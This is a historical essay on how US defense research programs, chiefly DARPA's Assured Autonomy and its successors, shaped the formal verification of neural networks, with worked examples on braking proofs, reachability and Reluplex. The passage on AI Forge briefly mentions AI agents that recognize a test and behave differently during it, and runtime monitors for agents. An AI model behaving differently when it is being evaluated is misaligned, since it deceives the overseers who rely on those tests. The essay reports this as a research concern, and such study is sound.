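# How Military Research Programs Shaped the Formal Verification of Machine Learning

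## Formal verification, learned components and the agencies involved

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Computer scientists first developed it for hand-written programs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the idea to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program always halts and always computes the factorial of its input. Industrial tools came decades later, and the aircraft industry adopted them early. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes one of these tools, Astrée, which checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms.

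From 2017, US defense agencies paid researchers to extend such proofs to vehicles that contain neural networks, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. The main effort was Assured Autonomy, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). This work raises two historical questions: what these programs changed in the verification of machine learning, and whether, by concentrating on controllers and perception, they influenced later work on language models or missed it.

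### Proof and testing

A car's controller might decide every tenth of a second whether to brake for a stationary obstacle. A tester can drive the car toward obstacles at many speeds and distances and count the collisions. Even if there are none, the tester has to extrapolate from those runs to all others. Testing this way gets very expensive when accidents are rare. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders by the program's manager, Neema (2017) quoted a RAND Corporation estimate that testing self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

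A proof starts from a model of the car instead. At speed v, with brakes that reliably deliver a deceleration b, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. But the controller looks only once every T seconds, and in between the car may speed up at a rate of up to A. So the controller may leave the brakes alone only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car can cover before the controller runs again, and the last is the stopping distance from the speed the car may have reached by then. At 20 meters per second, with b = 8, A = 2 and T = 0.1, the condition requires 27.5 meters, while a car that brakes immediately needs 25.

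The proof then uses induction. Suppose that the car can still stop in time at the start of a cycle. If the condition holds, the car can still stop in time at the end of the cycle. If the condition fails, the controller brakes, which also keeps the car able to stop in time. A car that starts out able to stop in time therefore never hits the obstacle, at any speed or distance the model allows. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains a proof of this kind, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof holds whatever acceleration the ordinary driving software chooses, because the safety controller overrides that software whenever the condition fails. The method is still in use. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives KeYmaera X proofs of safety (nothing bad happens) and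 liveness (a control strategy exists that gets the vehicle to its target) for a vehicle controller model.

The theorem applies only to the model, so the car can still crash if ice halves the braking force. Mistakes in the model can also be subtler than a wrong number. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), the source of the distance condition above, works through braking models with errors that let KeYmaera X accept a safety proof for a faulty controller.

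### The verification problem for a neural network

A neural network N takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, state the verification problem in a form that most of the field shares. Given an input condition φ and an output condition ψ, prove that

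for every x, if x meets φ, then N(x) meets ψ,

or else produce a counterexample, an x that meets φ while N(x) violates ψ. The two conditions together make up the specification. For a braking network, φ might be "speed between 15 and 20 meters per second, obstacle less than 20 meters away" and ψ "brake command of at least 80%". For an image classifier, φ might cover every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, with ψ requiring the same label for all of them. That property is local robustness. Trying out inputs can turn up a counterexample, but as Brix and colleagues point out, a search that finds none proves nothing.

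A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can determine whether each property holds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys only sound methods, many of which give up completeness for speed. They do this by over-approximation, computing a larger and simpler set that contains the exact set of outputs, because the exact set takes a lot of computation to find.

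A toy network shows how over-approximation loses precision. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, let one neuron compute ReLU(x) and another ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron calculates that both lie between 0 and 1, and therefore that the sum lies between 0 and 2, because it doesn't record that the two neurons are never active together. It can prove that the output stays below 2.5 but not that it stays below 1.5, though both are true. The wider range is safe to rely on, but it produces false alarms. Soundness also has limits, since Urban and Miné note that complete verifiers typically reason about exact real numbers, while the computer running the network rounds.

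The analysis so far is open-loop, meaning it covers only the network. Closed-loop analysis covers the network together with the machine it controls, over time. The braking specification above shows why the distinction matters. A verifier may prove that the network always brakes hard once the obstacle is less than 20 meters away. But a car moving at 20 meters per second needs 25 meters to stop, so if it starts braking at 20 meters, it will hit the obstacle even though the network meets its specification.

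Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as

xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, C(P(xₖ, eₖ))).

Here xₖ is the state of the vehicle at step k, such as its position and speed, and eₖ represents its surroundings. The camera P turns both into an image, the network C turns the image into a command, and the physics D turns the command into the next state. The reachable set contains every state the system can enter from a given set of starting states. The system is safe up to a given step if the reachable set up to that step contains no unsafe states. Verifiers usually compute an over-approximation of the reachable set, and the errors accumulate because the result for one step is the starting point for the next. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes one method that unrolls the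 loop for a limited number of steps and another that replaces the continuous states with a finite number of cells, which allows conclusions about unlimited time.

### Why trained networks resist the older methods

The engineer who wrote the braking condition can explain why each term is there, and the older verification methods depend on this. Turing proved a small lemma for each instruction of the factorial program and then combined them. In avionics, engineers write a contract for each function and prove the functions one at a time. In one industrial account that Urban and Miné summarize, the solver proved 95% of these proof obligations automatically.

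A neural network also has instructions, millions of multiplications and additions, but nobody decided what a particular weight should achieve, so there is no requirement to check it against. Urban and Miné add that training is highly non-deterministic, while certifying critical software requires predictability and a traceable development process.

Moving from the parts to the whole does not always make specification easier. Albarghouthi argues that full correctness is out of reach for tasks such as recognizing cats or translating English into Hindi, because people use learning for exactly the tasks they cannot define mathematically. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask how one would specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects on the road. Cai and colleagues face the same problem with braking, because "every image of a car 5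 meters ahead" is not a mathematical set. The images depend on the weather, the car's appearance and whatever else is on the road.

DARPA calls a learned component a "learning-enabled component". Its *Assured Autonomy* defines this as a component whose behavior depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates through learning while operating in a changing, unstructured environment. The updating matters because assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe, and the established standards for it assume that the system stops learning once it is in service. Neema's briefing illustrated the difference with brakes. Engineers can provide safety assurance for an electronic brake that a driver operates, but not yet for one that brakes by itself using a camera, a trained network and an adaptive control system.

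Researchers can work around the missing specification in two ways. They can prove only selected properties, such as local robustness, or they can specify the behavior of the whole vehicle, as Seshia and colleagues recommend. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and does not mention the learned component. Both approaches suit vehicles because people broadly agree on what a collision is.

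### The agencies and their programs

The US Defense Department set up DARPA, its agency for high-risk research, in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year and spend it mainly on contracts with companies, universities and other outside organizations. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the Air Force's main research and development center, has about 11,000 military, civilian and contractor personnel. It does its own research and also works with industry. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) is the part of AFRL that manages basic research, and it spends roughly 70% of its budget on grants to academics.

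A DARPA program begins with a program manager, usually someone from a university, a company or military research who serves a term of three to five years. The manager picks a problem, sets the milestones and publishes a solicitation. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported the one for Assured Autonomy, a "broad agency announcement", in August 2017 (*DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications*). Outside teams submit proposals, and the manager chooses among them. Unlike a counterpart at the National Science Foundation, the manager does not have to consult peer reviewers, but DARPA's leadership must approve the choice. When a basic technology is new, according to *The DARPA Model*, the agency often funds several teams with different approaches to see which is most promising. The work runs in phases, and the manager can end a project that falls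 short of its milestones and move the money elsewhere. One person therefore has considerable influence over which problems dozens of researchers work on for several years.

### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including where nobody has written the intention down precisely. The unwritten part is fairly small for a braking controller, but it is most of the problem for a language model, a network trained to predict text. Predicting text well does not by itself make a system useful or safe for its users. Alignment had been a largely theoretical concern, but it became everyday engineering when companies wanted to offer language models as assistants. They had to decide how a model should handle an ambiguous request, a false premise or a plea for help with a crime, and then train it to do so.

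It is hard to see what φ and ψ would be for a chatbot, because nobody can list the requests people will make or give a formula for a good answer. Seshia and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2017, when they wrote that specifying a learned component was hard, "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test". They proposed specifying the larger system around the component instead. For a component in a car, that system is the car, but for a chatbot it includes whatever the user does with the answer.

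### What would count as influence

Funding alone does not show influence. A paper's acknowledgments identify who paid for the work, but the researchers might have done it with other money. Better evidence would be that outsiders adopted a program's tools or took up the problems it posed, that people who met or trained in the program went on to lead the field, or that its vocabulary spread. The organizers of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, openly pursue similar aims, which Brix and colleagues list as common file formats, fair comparison of tools, steering future research, and bringing researchers together.

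Research on verifying neural networks predates DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, so DARPA did not start the field. Urban and Miné credit the first verification method for neural networks to Pulina and Tacchella, who published it in 2010 and tried it on a network with three hidden neurons. Seshia and colleagues released the first version of their list of challenges in July 2016, a year before Assured Autonomy. DARPA (2017) announced the program as "building on recent breakthroughs" in autonomous systems and formal methods. Urban and Miné, writing in Paris, attribute the growing interest in the subject mostly to the automotive and avionics industries.

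Ideas also move from the field to the agency, because DARPA recruits its managers from the research community and relies on them to bring that community's problems with them. Neema managed programs there from July 2016 to September 2022 and, according to DARPA's speaker biography *Dr Sandeep Neema*, has been a professor at Vanderbilt University since August 2020. When a program and the field take up the same problem, either may have prompted the other to do so.

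Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the programs. The closest comparison is with research groups that took no American defense money, but it is a poor one because those groups read the same papers and often test their tools on the same benchmarks. A claim of influence is therefore most credible when someone can trace a specific path, such as unfunded groups adopting a benchmark that first appeared inside a program. It is much weaker when the only evidence is that spending and publications rose in the same years.

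## What the program documents asked for, 2017 to 2026

DARPA's solicitations and briefings, written before the work was done, show what the agency wanted to fund. They are good evidence of intent, since a team that ignored them was unlikely to win a contract. From 2017 to 2026, DARPA kept asking for guarantees about machine learning, but it changed which systems the guarantees should cover and, less openly, what it meant by a guarantee.

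### What Assured Autonomy built on

By 2015, Pentagon strategists had concluded that testing every state and every range of inputs in autonomous systems was "an unachievable goal." They wanted "a fundamental change" in how the department verifies them. Neema quoted their strategy for testing autonomous systems in the Assured Autonomy briefing.

A year later the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, made trust the main condition for using autonomy more widely. The board said that designers have to build a system that is trustworthy for its missions, and that once the system is in service, people or other machines have to be able to tell whether it is still working "within its envelope of competence". It recommended new methods of testing and simulation but, because of the budget, no major new programs. DARPA adopted the board's division between design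 and operation when it launched Assured Autonomy in August 2017, and reused its phrase "inevitable variations in operational trustworthiness". Other defense funding followed more slowly. The Autonomy CoI, a Pentagon "community of interest", put the department's spending on autonomy research at about $520 million for 2018 and still described investment in dedicated testing and verification work as low.

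Assured Autonomy also had a technical predecessor in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA program that used formal methods to protect vehicle software from hackers. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code in a hobby quadcopter and divided the code on its mission computer into partitions, so that an attacker who broke into one could not reach the others. They then turned to Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter whose flight-control computer a team of professional hackers had taken over. After the researchers secured it, the hackers had six weeks to get in again and failed, even when they could start from inside the partition that ran the camera. DARPA later repeated that attack in flight with two test pilots on board.

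Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the program used two aircraft because any researcher could work on the open-source quadcopter, while only Boeing's engineers had access to the helicopter, Little Bird. Researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, and vehicle experts then applied them to Little Bird.

The account of the hacking tests comes from the agency that paid for the work, but the tests were hard. Their success depended on conditions that a neural network does not meet. Programmers had written the new code so that they could prove properties of it, and the central property, that an intruder in one partition cannot get into another, is easy to state.

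### Conditional evidence and the four technical areas

Neema's design for Assured Autonomy started from the assurance case, a structured argument that links safety claims to supporting evidence. Engineers normally collect this evidence before a product goes into service. Neema argued that much of the evidence is conditional when a system contains learned components.

Suppose a team proves that an unmanned ship always stays 500 meters away from other vessels, provided that its classifier identifies them correctly and the ship turns as fast as its model predicts. The proof supports the safety claim only while both conditions hold, so an assurance monitor, which is software that watches the running system, has to check them at sea. If fog causes the classifier to misidentify vessels, the safety argument can no longer rely on the proof, and the ship may have to slow down or hand control to a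 person. Neema called this approach "continual assurance". Engineers give a provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings change.

The program divided the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered tools for building and verifying systems with learned components. Proving safety and liveness was one of six research challenges here, next to simulations that provoke unexpected behavior and better test coverage.
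- Assurance monitoring and control covered learning algorithms that take safety into account, and monitors that enforce hard limits while the vehicle runs.
- Dynamic assurance meant giving assurance cases a formal meaning, so that software could recompute the confidence they deserve during operation.
- Integration and experimentation supplied the vehicles, the simulators and the problems for everyone else to solve.

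A contractor that supplied a vehicle could not also work in the other three areas, which separated the people who set the problems from the people who solved them. DARPA expected to choose two vehicles, to show that the methods did not depend on one kind of machine. Both vehicles had to be unclassified, and their suppliers had to write unrestricted challenge problems that "abstract the key difficulties" for the other teams. DARPA also wanted the resulting tools to be public. This openness resembles that of the open quadcopter in HACMS, and it affects the program's influence because outsiders can adopt only the problems and tools they can access.

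The schedule ran from May 2018 to April 2022, with one phase of 18 months and two of 15. To show bidders what the phases might contain, Neema sketched a sample problem in which an unmanned surface ship has to avoid collisions while trailing a vessel that is trying to evade it. In phase 1, the ship would learn to recognize objects by sight and infer how they should behave under COLREGS, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. In phase 2, it would learn the evader's tactics and choose its own course, through imitation or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). In phase 3, it would learn to predict how both vessels move. The first two demonstrations would be in simulation and the last on a physical stand-in for the ship.

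COLREGS is a convenient source of specifications because governments have already agreed on it. When two powered ships meet head-on, each must turn to starboard, which an engineer can write as a condition on positions and headings. Other rules are vaguer, such as those that require a change of course to be large enough for the other ship to notice readily or let a captain depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Someone has to define these numerically before a verifier can use them. Neema asked for an assurance case for COLREGS. An assurance case can draw on tests and simulations as well as proofs, so bidders did not have to promise to prove compliance with every rule.

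### The targets and the systems that fit them

Neema's briefing also contained a table of targets, marked "illustration purposes". Bidders could propose their own metrics, as long as these served the same objectives.

| | State of the art in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components | not applicable | 1–2 (low) | 2–4 (mid) | 4–6 (high) |
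| Monitoring overhead | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The last row shows how much DARPA hoped to get from proofs, simulation and monitoring. If a vehicle completes n independent trials without an accident, the 95% confidence upper limit on its accident rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. That limit is 0.03% after 10,000 accident-free trials and 26% after 10. A team that cut its trials from 10,000 to 10 would therefore have to get nearly all its confidence from proofs, simulation and monitoring.

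The state dimensions in the top row are the numbers that describe the system at a given moment. A ship on flat water needs about six: two for its position, and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways drift and rate of turn. Twenty dimensions are enough for three ships, and 100 for sixteen. A verifier that divided each dimension into only ten intervals would have 10²⁰ combinations to check for 20 dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ for 100. That is too many to check one at a time, so a team could meet the targets only by over-approximating, or by proving things about parts of the system and combining the results.

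The same figures are tiny for a camera, though, since even a grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers. The table does not count the image because it is not part of the state. A team could therefore report progress on the main measure of scale with a controller that read position and speed from instruments, while a team that took on the much harder problem of putting a camera in the loop got no extra credit in that row. The count of learned components similarly ignores size, so a controller with a few hundred neurons and an image classifier with millions of weights each count as one. The labels "low", "mid" and "high" presumably refer to complexity, but Neema did not define them.

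The limit on monitoring overhead also favors simple systems. By the end of the program, a monitor was supposed to use less than 10% of the vehicle's normal resources. Checking a measured speed against a limit takes almost no computation, but checking whether a vision network's output matches the scene may take another large network.

So the easiest way to do well on these measures was to verify small controllers whose states sensors can measure directly. I would not infer more than that from the table, because other parts of the briefing emphasized vision. The sample problem began with a visual classifier, and Neema illustrated the whole challenge with a car that brakes using a camera.

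Neema's briefing also listed two research topics that are not specific to vehicles, safe reinforcement learning and distribution shift. In safe reinforcement learning, a system respects safety constraints while it is still learning. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that DARPA wanted learning algorithms with such constraints built in. Distribution shift occurs when the data a system meets in service differ from its training data, and Neema wanted monitors that detect the shift and estimate how far performance falls as the surroundings change. A language model faces the same problem when people make requests unlike anything in its training, so this part of the program overlaps with alignment. The overlap is limited because DARPA wanted evidence that a system meets "explicitly stated functional and safety goals", while alignment also has to deal with unstated goals.

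Assured Autonomy covered cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control. Language models fell outside the program for that reason, not because DARPA excluded them. Neema defined learned components broadly to encourage tools that would work for many kinds of learning, but gave priority to military vehicles. In May 2022 the Pentagon's test office still described the program in Neema's words, although by then it listed William Martin as the project lead.

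### Adversarial inputs and symbolic reasoning

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) was the solicitation for a four-year program on adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make a learned component err, for example by changing pixels in a digital image or putting stickers on a street sign. Every team building defenses had to handle still images and either audio or video. Text was optional, as were infrared and laser sensors.

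DARPA planned to score the defenses with two ratios. Let N be the accuracy of a system that nobody is attacking, P its accuracy under attack without a defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. Then

defense figure of merit = (M − P)/(N − P),

improvement over baseline defense = (M − P)/(B − P).

The first ratio is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. For images, DARPA wanted it to exceed 0.3 in phase 1, 0.7 in phase 2 and 0.95 in phase 3. If an attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, a ratio of 0.95 means the defense brings it back to 86%. The second ratio had to exceed 3 for images by phase 3, and 100 for sound and video. In the same example, a new defense that restored the full 90% could exceed 100 only if accuracy under the existing defense was below 10.8%. The target makes sense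 only if DARPA expected existing defenses for sound and video to be close to useless.

These ratios measure accuracy in experiments, so teams could meet them without a proof, despite the program's name. The teams also had to use attacks that others had published, because DARPA ruled out inventing new ones. A proof of local robustness would also cover small changes that no attacker has thought of yet. DARPA left room for such work in a separate theory area, where it asked for defenses with performance bounds. It also pointed out that the best defense then available might protect against changes that are small by one measure but not against changes that are small by another. Local robustness has the same weakness.

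GARD moved the program documents toward much larger networks. DARPA told teams to expect datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Each photograph is usually given to a classifier as about 150,000 numbers. But the network no longer had to be part of a vehicle. The scenarios tested what a network recognized or predicted, so a team could meet the targets without showing how a mistake would affect a machine that acted on it.

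In the next solicitation, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with verification tools that explore a vehicle's behavior, monitors that detect when a learned component departs from what its designers expected, and a framework for assurance cases. It then named two problems that these had not solved. When a verifier finds a defect in a network, engineers can do little except retrain it, and retraining may not remove the defect. And a monitor that keeps switching to a fallback may keep the vehicle safe while preventing it from finishing its mission. DARPA was making the case for a new program, so it had a reason to emphasize what was missing, but both complaints follow from how the methods work. For example, a proof attempt can show that a network is unsafe without showing which weights to change.

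ANSR aimed to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works on explicit rules, equations or small programs. In one scheme DARPA sketched, training alternates between two steps. The network adjusts its weights to fit the data, then a search looks for a combination of known equations or program parts that reproduces the same data. The result feeds back into the next round. Engineers can check the symbolic part against a specification. DARPA cited a reinforcement learning system from 2020 as grounds for optimism. That system learned its policies as short, verifiable programs and avoided crashes in surroundings it had not seen before.

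The test mission was for a drone to survey a crowded city without a human pilot. DARPA wanted strong guarantees that the drone would avoid collisions and perform its mission, but conceded that nobody could analyze all its possible behavior in advance. Teams therefore had to map an "assured region", where the specification provably holds, make it as large as possible relative to the expected mission, and estimate the risk everywhere else. Performance was supposed to fall by less than 5% in adversarial tests that changed, for example, how people and vehicles moved through a scene.

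Language models appear in this solicitation mainly as an example of an approach to avoid. DARPA wrote in June 2022 that the trend toward models with hundreds of billions of parameters was "not sustainable" because of the data and computing they require, and that it did not suit military systems with little access to either. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the models kept growing. DARPA's forecast proved poor, though its point about computing power on board a drone was reasonable.

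### Guarantees for generative models

Two years later DARPA started AI Quantified (AIQ), under program manager Patrick Shafto, to study the models it had passed over. DARPA (2024) introduced the program by noting that nobody can guarantee that a chatbot will answer a question correctly. The solicitation, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), asked for "mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI". Teams would test their theories on open models, such as Meta's language model Llama, and on at least one other model, which could be an image generator.

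The program's questions fall into three levels. At the lowest level, researchers must use a model's results on some problems to predict how it will do on a particular new one. At the next, they predict its performance on a class of problems, such as logical reasoning. At the highest, they work out which architecture suits a given class, ideally before training the model.

Some of the mathematics DARPA suggested is also used in verification. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple L of the change in its input. If L is small, a test at one point limits how much the output can differ nearby, and local robustness proofs can use the same reasoning. But the main target is accurate prediction of test results. At the lowest level, a prediction has to come within 5% of the value that a test later gives. A method that predicts a score of 88% for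 a model that then scores 90% has succeeded, even though the model gets one answer in ten wrong and nobody knows in advance which one. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the forecast and, unlike a proof over every input in a set, does not rule out any particular bad answer.

DARPA had a practical reason for this choice. Its *AIQ* observes that people test models with quizzes, and that a model may answer differently when someone rewords a question. Forecasting a model's performance on new questions is useful even without a general definition of a good answer.

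CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2026, makes proof a goal again. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, companies usually "tack" reasoning software onto a language model, which gives only weak assurance. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the program's manager, Grosof (2026), defined assurance as verifiability by automatic proof, together with explanations that people can follow. The program is meant for systems that combine several AI components, such as those used in logistics, war games and target selection. Grosof wants rules, such as one forbidding an attack too close to a school bus, to be built into the model instead of placed around it.

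CLARA's targets are stricter in form than AIQ's. In both phases, the composed system must be "fully verifiable" and make no more errors than the best existing system. Phase 1 requires at least one kind of machine learning and one kind of automated reasoning, and phase 2 adds a second kind of machine learning. The computing time needed to draw conclusions may grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, and in phase 2 the same limit applies to training.

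Grosof illustrated how this might be possible with an example about probabilities. Describing every possible dependence among 600 true-or-false statements takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than any computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, each group needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, for a total of 61,440. The saving depends on the groups actually being independent.

Grosof uses "verifiability" to mean checking a CLARA system's outputs by proving each one. Unlike a proof about a braking controller, such a proof shows that a conclusion follows from the rules and facts the system used. If an image network wrongly reports that there is no school bus nearby, the system can still give a valid proof that an attack is permitted. Ruling this out would require verifying the image network too, which would again be hampered by the lack of a specification for "school bus".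 Grosof's briefing mentions language models as an example of a neural network, but no target refers to them specifically.

DARPA's joint program with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, *AI Forge*, takes up problems that alignment researchers also study. *AI Forge* (2026) lists research challenges for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and for agents built on them. It defines AI control as techniques for systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the definition of alignment. It describes failures such as goal misspecification, where the training objective does not capture what people wanted, and goal misgeneralization, where behavior that worked in training fails in a new situation. It also warns about agents that recognize a test and behave differently during it.

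DARPA still uses the older vocabulary in *AI Forge*, asking for evaluations that contribute to an assurance case, monitors that intervene while an agent is running, and "provably secure-by-construction" sandboxes. The sandboxes resemble the partitions in HACMS, since the proof would cover the sandbox and not the agent inside it. Unlike the earlier programs, *AI Forge* sets no numerical targets.

The wording of *AI Forge* suggests that DARPA was taking ideas from alignment research, at least by 2026. The document uses "goal misgeneralization", a term from alignment research, and DARPA says that it drew the challenges partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies. Information also went from DARPA to alignment researchers. Universities could find DARPA's call for submissions in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers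 read.

### Requests and results

None of these documents shows whether anyone did what DARPA asked. The ANSR solicitation credits Assured Autonomy with producing tools but does not report how many state dimensions they handled or how many physical trials they saved. DARPA's *GARD* lists public products, including a testbed called Armory and a dataset of physical patches that fool object detectors, but does not report whether any defense reached 0.95.

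There is less evidence about the newer programs. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract to build AIQ's evaluation software, so at least one company responded to the request. For CLARA, DARPA (2026) gave a target award date of June 16, 2026 and an expected start date of June 22, but these are only plans. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page of the program's online forum, lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

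A solicitation can also describe research that was already under way. The 2020 system that DARPA cited for ANSR, for example, predates the program by two years. The published proofs and algorithms from Assured Autonomy's teams would be the evidence for whether they ever verified anything near 100 dimensions, and whether they used their own methods to do it.

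## Proofs about a single neural network

Researchers were already developing methods for proving properties of a single network when DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017. Six months earlier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had proved properties of networks with 300 neurons each in *Reluplex*, while earlier dedicated tools had handled about 20 neurons. These 300-neuron networks came from a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding, and researchers have tested verifiers on them ever since.

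### The ACAS Xu networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a warning system developed in response to midair collisions. A newer system, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table. Engineers compute the table in advance by solving an optimization problem that weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Katz and colleagues cite work on this approach that MIT Lincoln Laboratory published in 2011 and 2012, and thank a Federal Aviation Administration official for comments. Lincoln Laboratory works mainly for the Defense Department, so the collision-avoidance problem has some military background, but it grew out of civil air traffic and is older than Assured Autonomy.

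ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. It has flown in demonstrations on NASA's Ikhana aircraft, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for current avionics, as *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

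Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft, its heading ψ relative to one's own, one's own speed v and the other aircraft's speed w. Six layers of 50 ReLU neurons each turn these into five scores. One is for "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and the others are for weak and strong turns to either side. The recommended action is the one with the lowest score.

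Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying toward one's own, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

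These networks are unusually well suited to proof. Every input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write down which situations a property should cover, much as for the braking controller. There are only five inputs, so a verifier has few dimensions to search. And because the networks imitate a table, engineers can check a strange answer against it. A network that reads camera images has none of these advantages. Proof also met a practical need. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, which also gives answers at every point between the tested ones.

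### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

A ReLU neuron is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear programming solver can quickly determine whether any input that produces those states violates the property. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

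A general shortcut is unlikely because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method that always found one would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Katz and colleagues argue this by building one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and has to decide whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can evaluate that clause:

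1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up n such clauses outputs n exactly when all of them are true. A verifier that always determines whether the output stays below n can therefore solve 3-SAT.

A network's inputs can lie between 0 and 1, so the original proof had to force each input x close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues did this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a small number. This left a gap, because the expression equals 0 at x = 0.5, which the requirement allows. The argument works if the expression has to equal ε, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this and another flaw, and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also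 traced the difficulty to the choice of neuron states. If the number of ReLU neurons is limited, the time needed grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem.

All of this concerns the worst case. Actual networks can be much easier, and the practical methods depend on that.

### Reluplex and Marabou

A small example shows how the methods differ. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

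h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. The task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Plain intervals fail, as they did for the one-input toy network, because they discard every relation between neurons. Both differences range from −1 to 1, so the intervals show only that y ≤ 2.

Reluplex keeps all the relations and searches for a counterexample. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each neuron gets two variables, z for its value before the ReLU and h for its value after it, and the algorithm temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). It then repairs one fault at a time, either a variable outside its limits or a mismatched pair. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after repairing the same pair five times.

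Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs, and in the example this completes the proof without any splitting. Suppose y is at least 1.5. Neither h₁ nor h₂ can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.5. A neuron with a positive output is active, so its input equals its output. That makes both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ at least 0.5, which is impossible because they add up to zero, so there is no counterexample.

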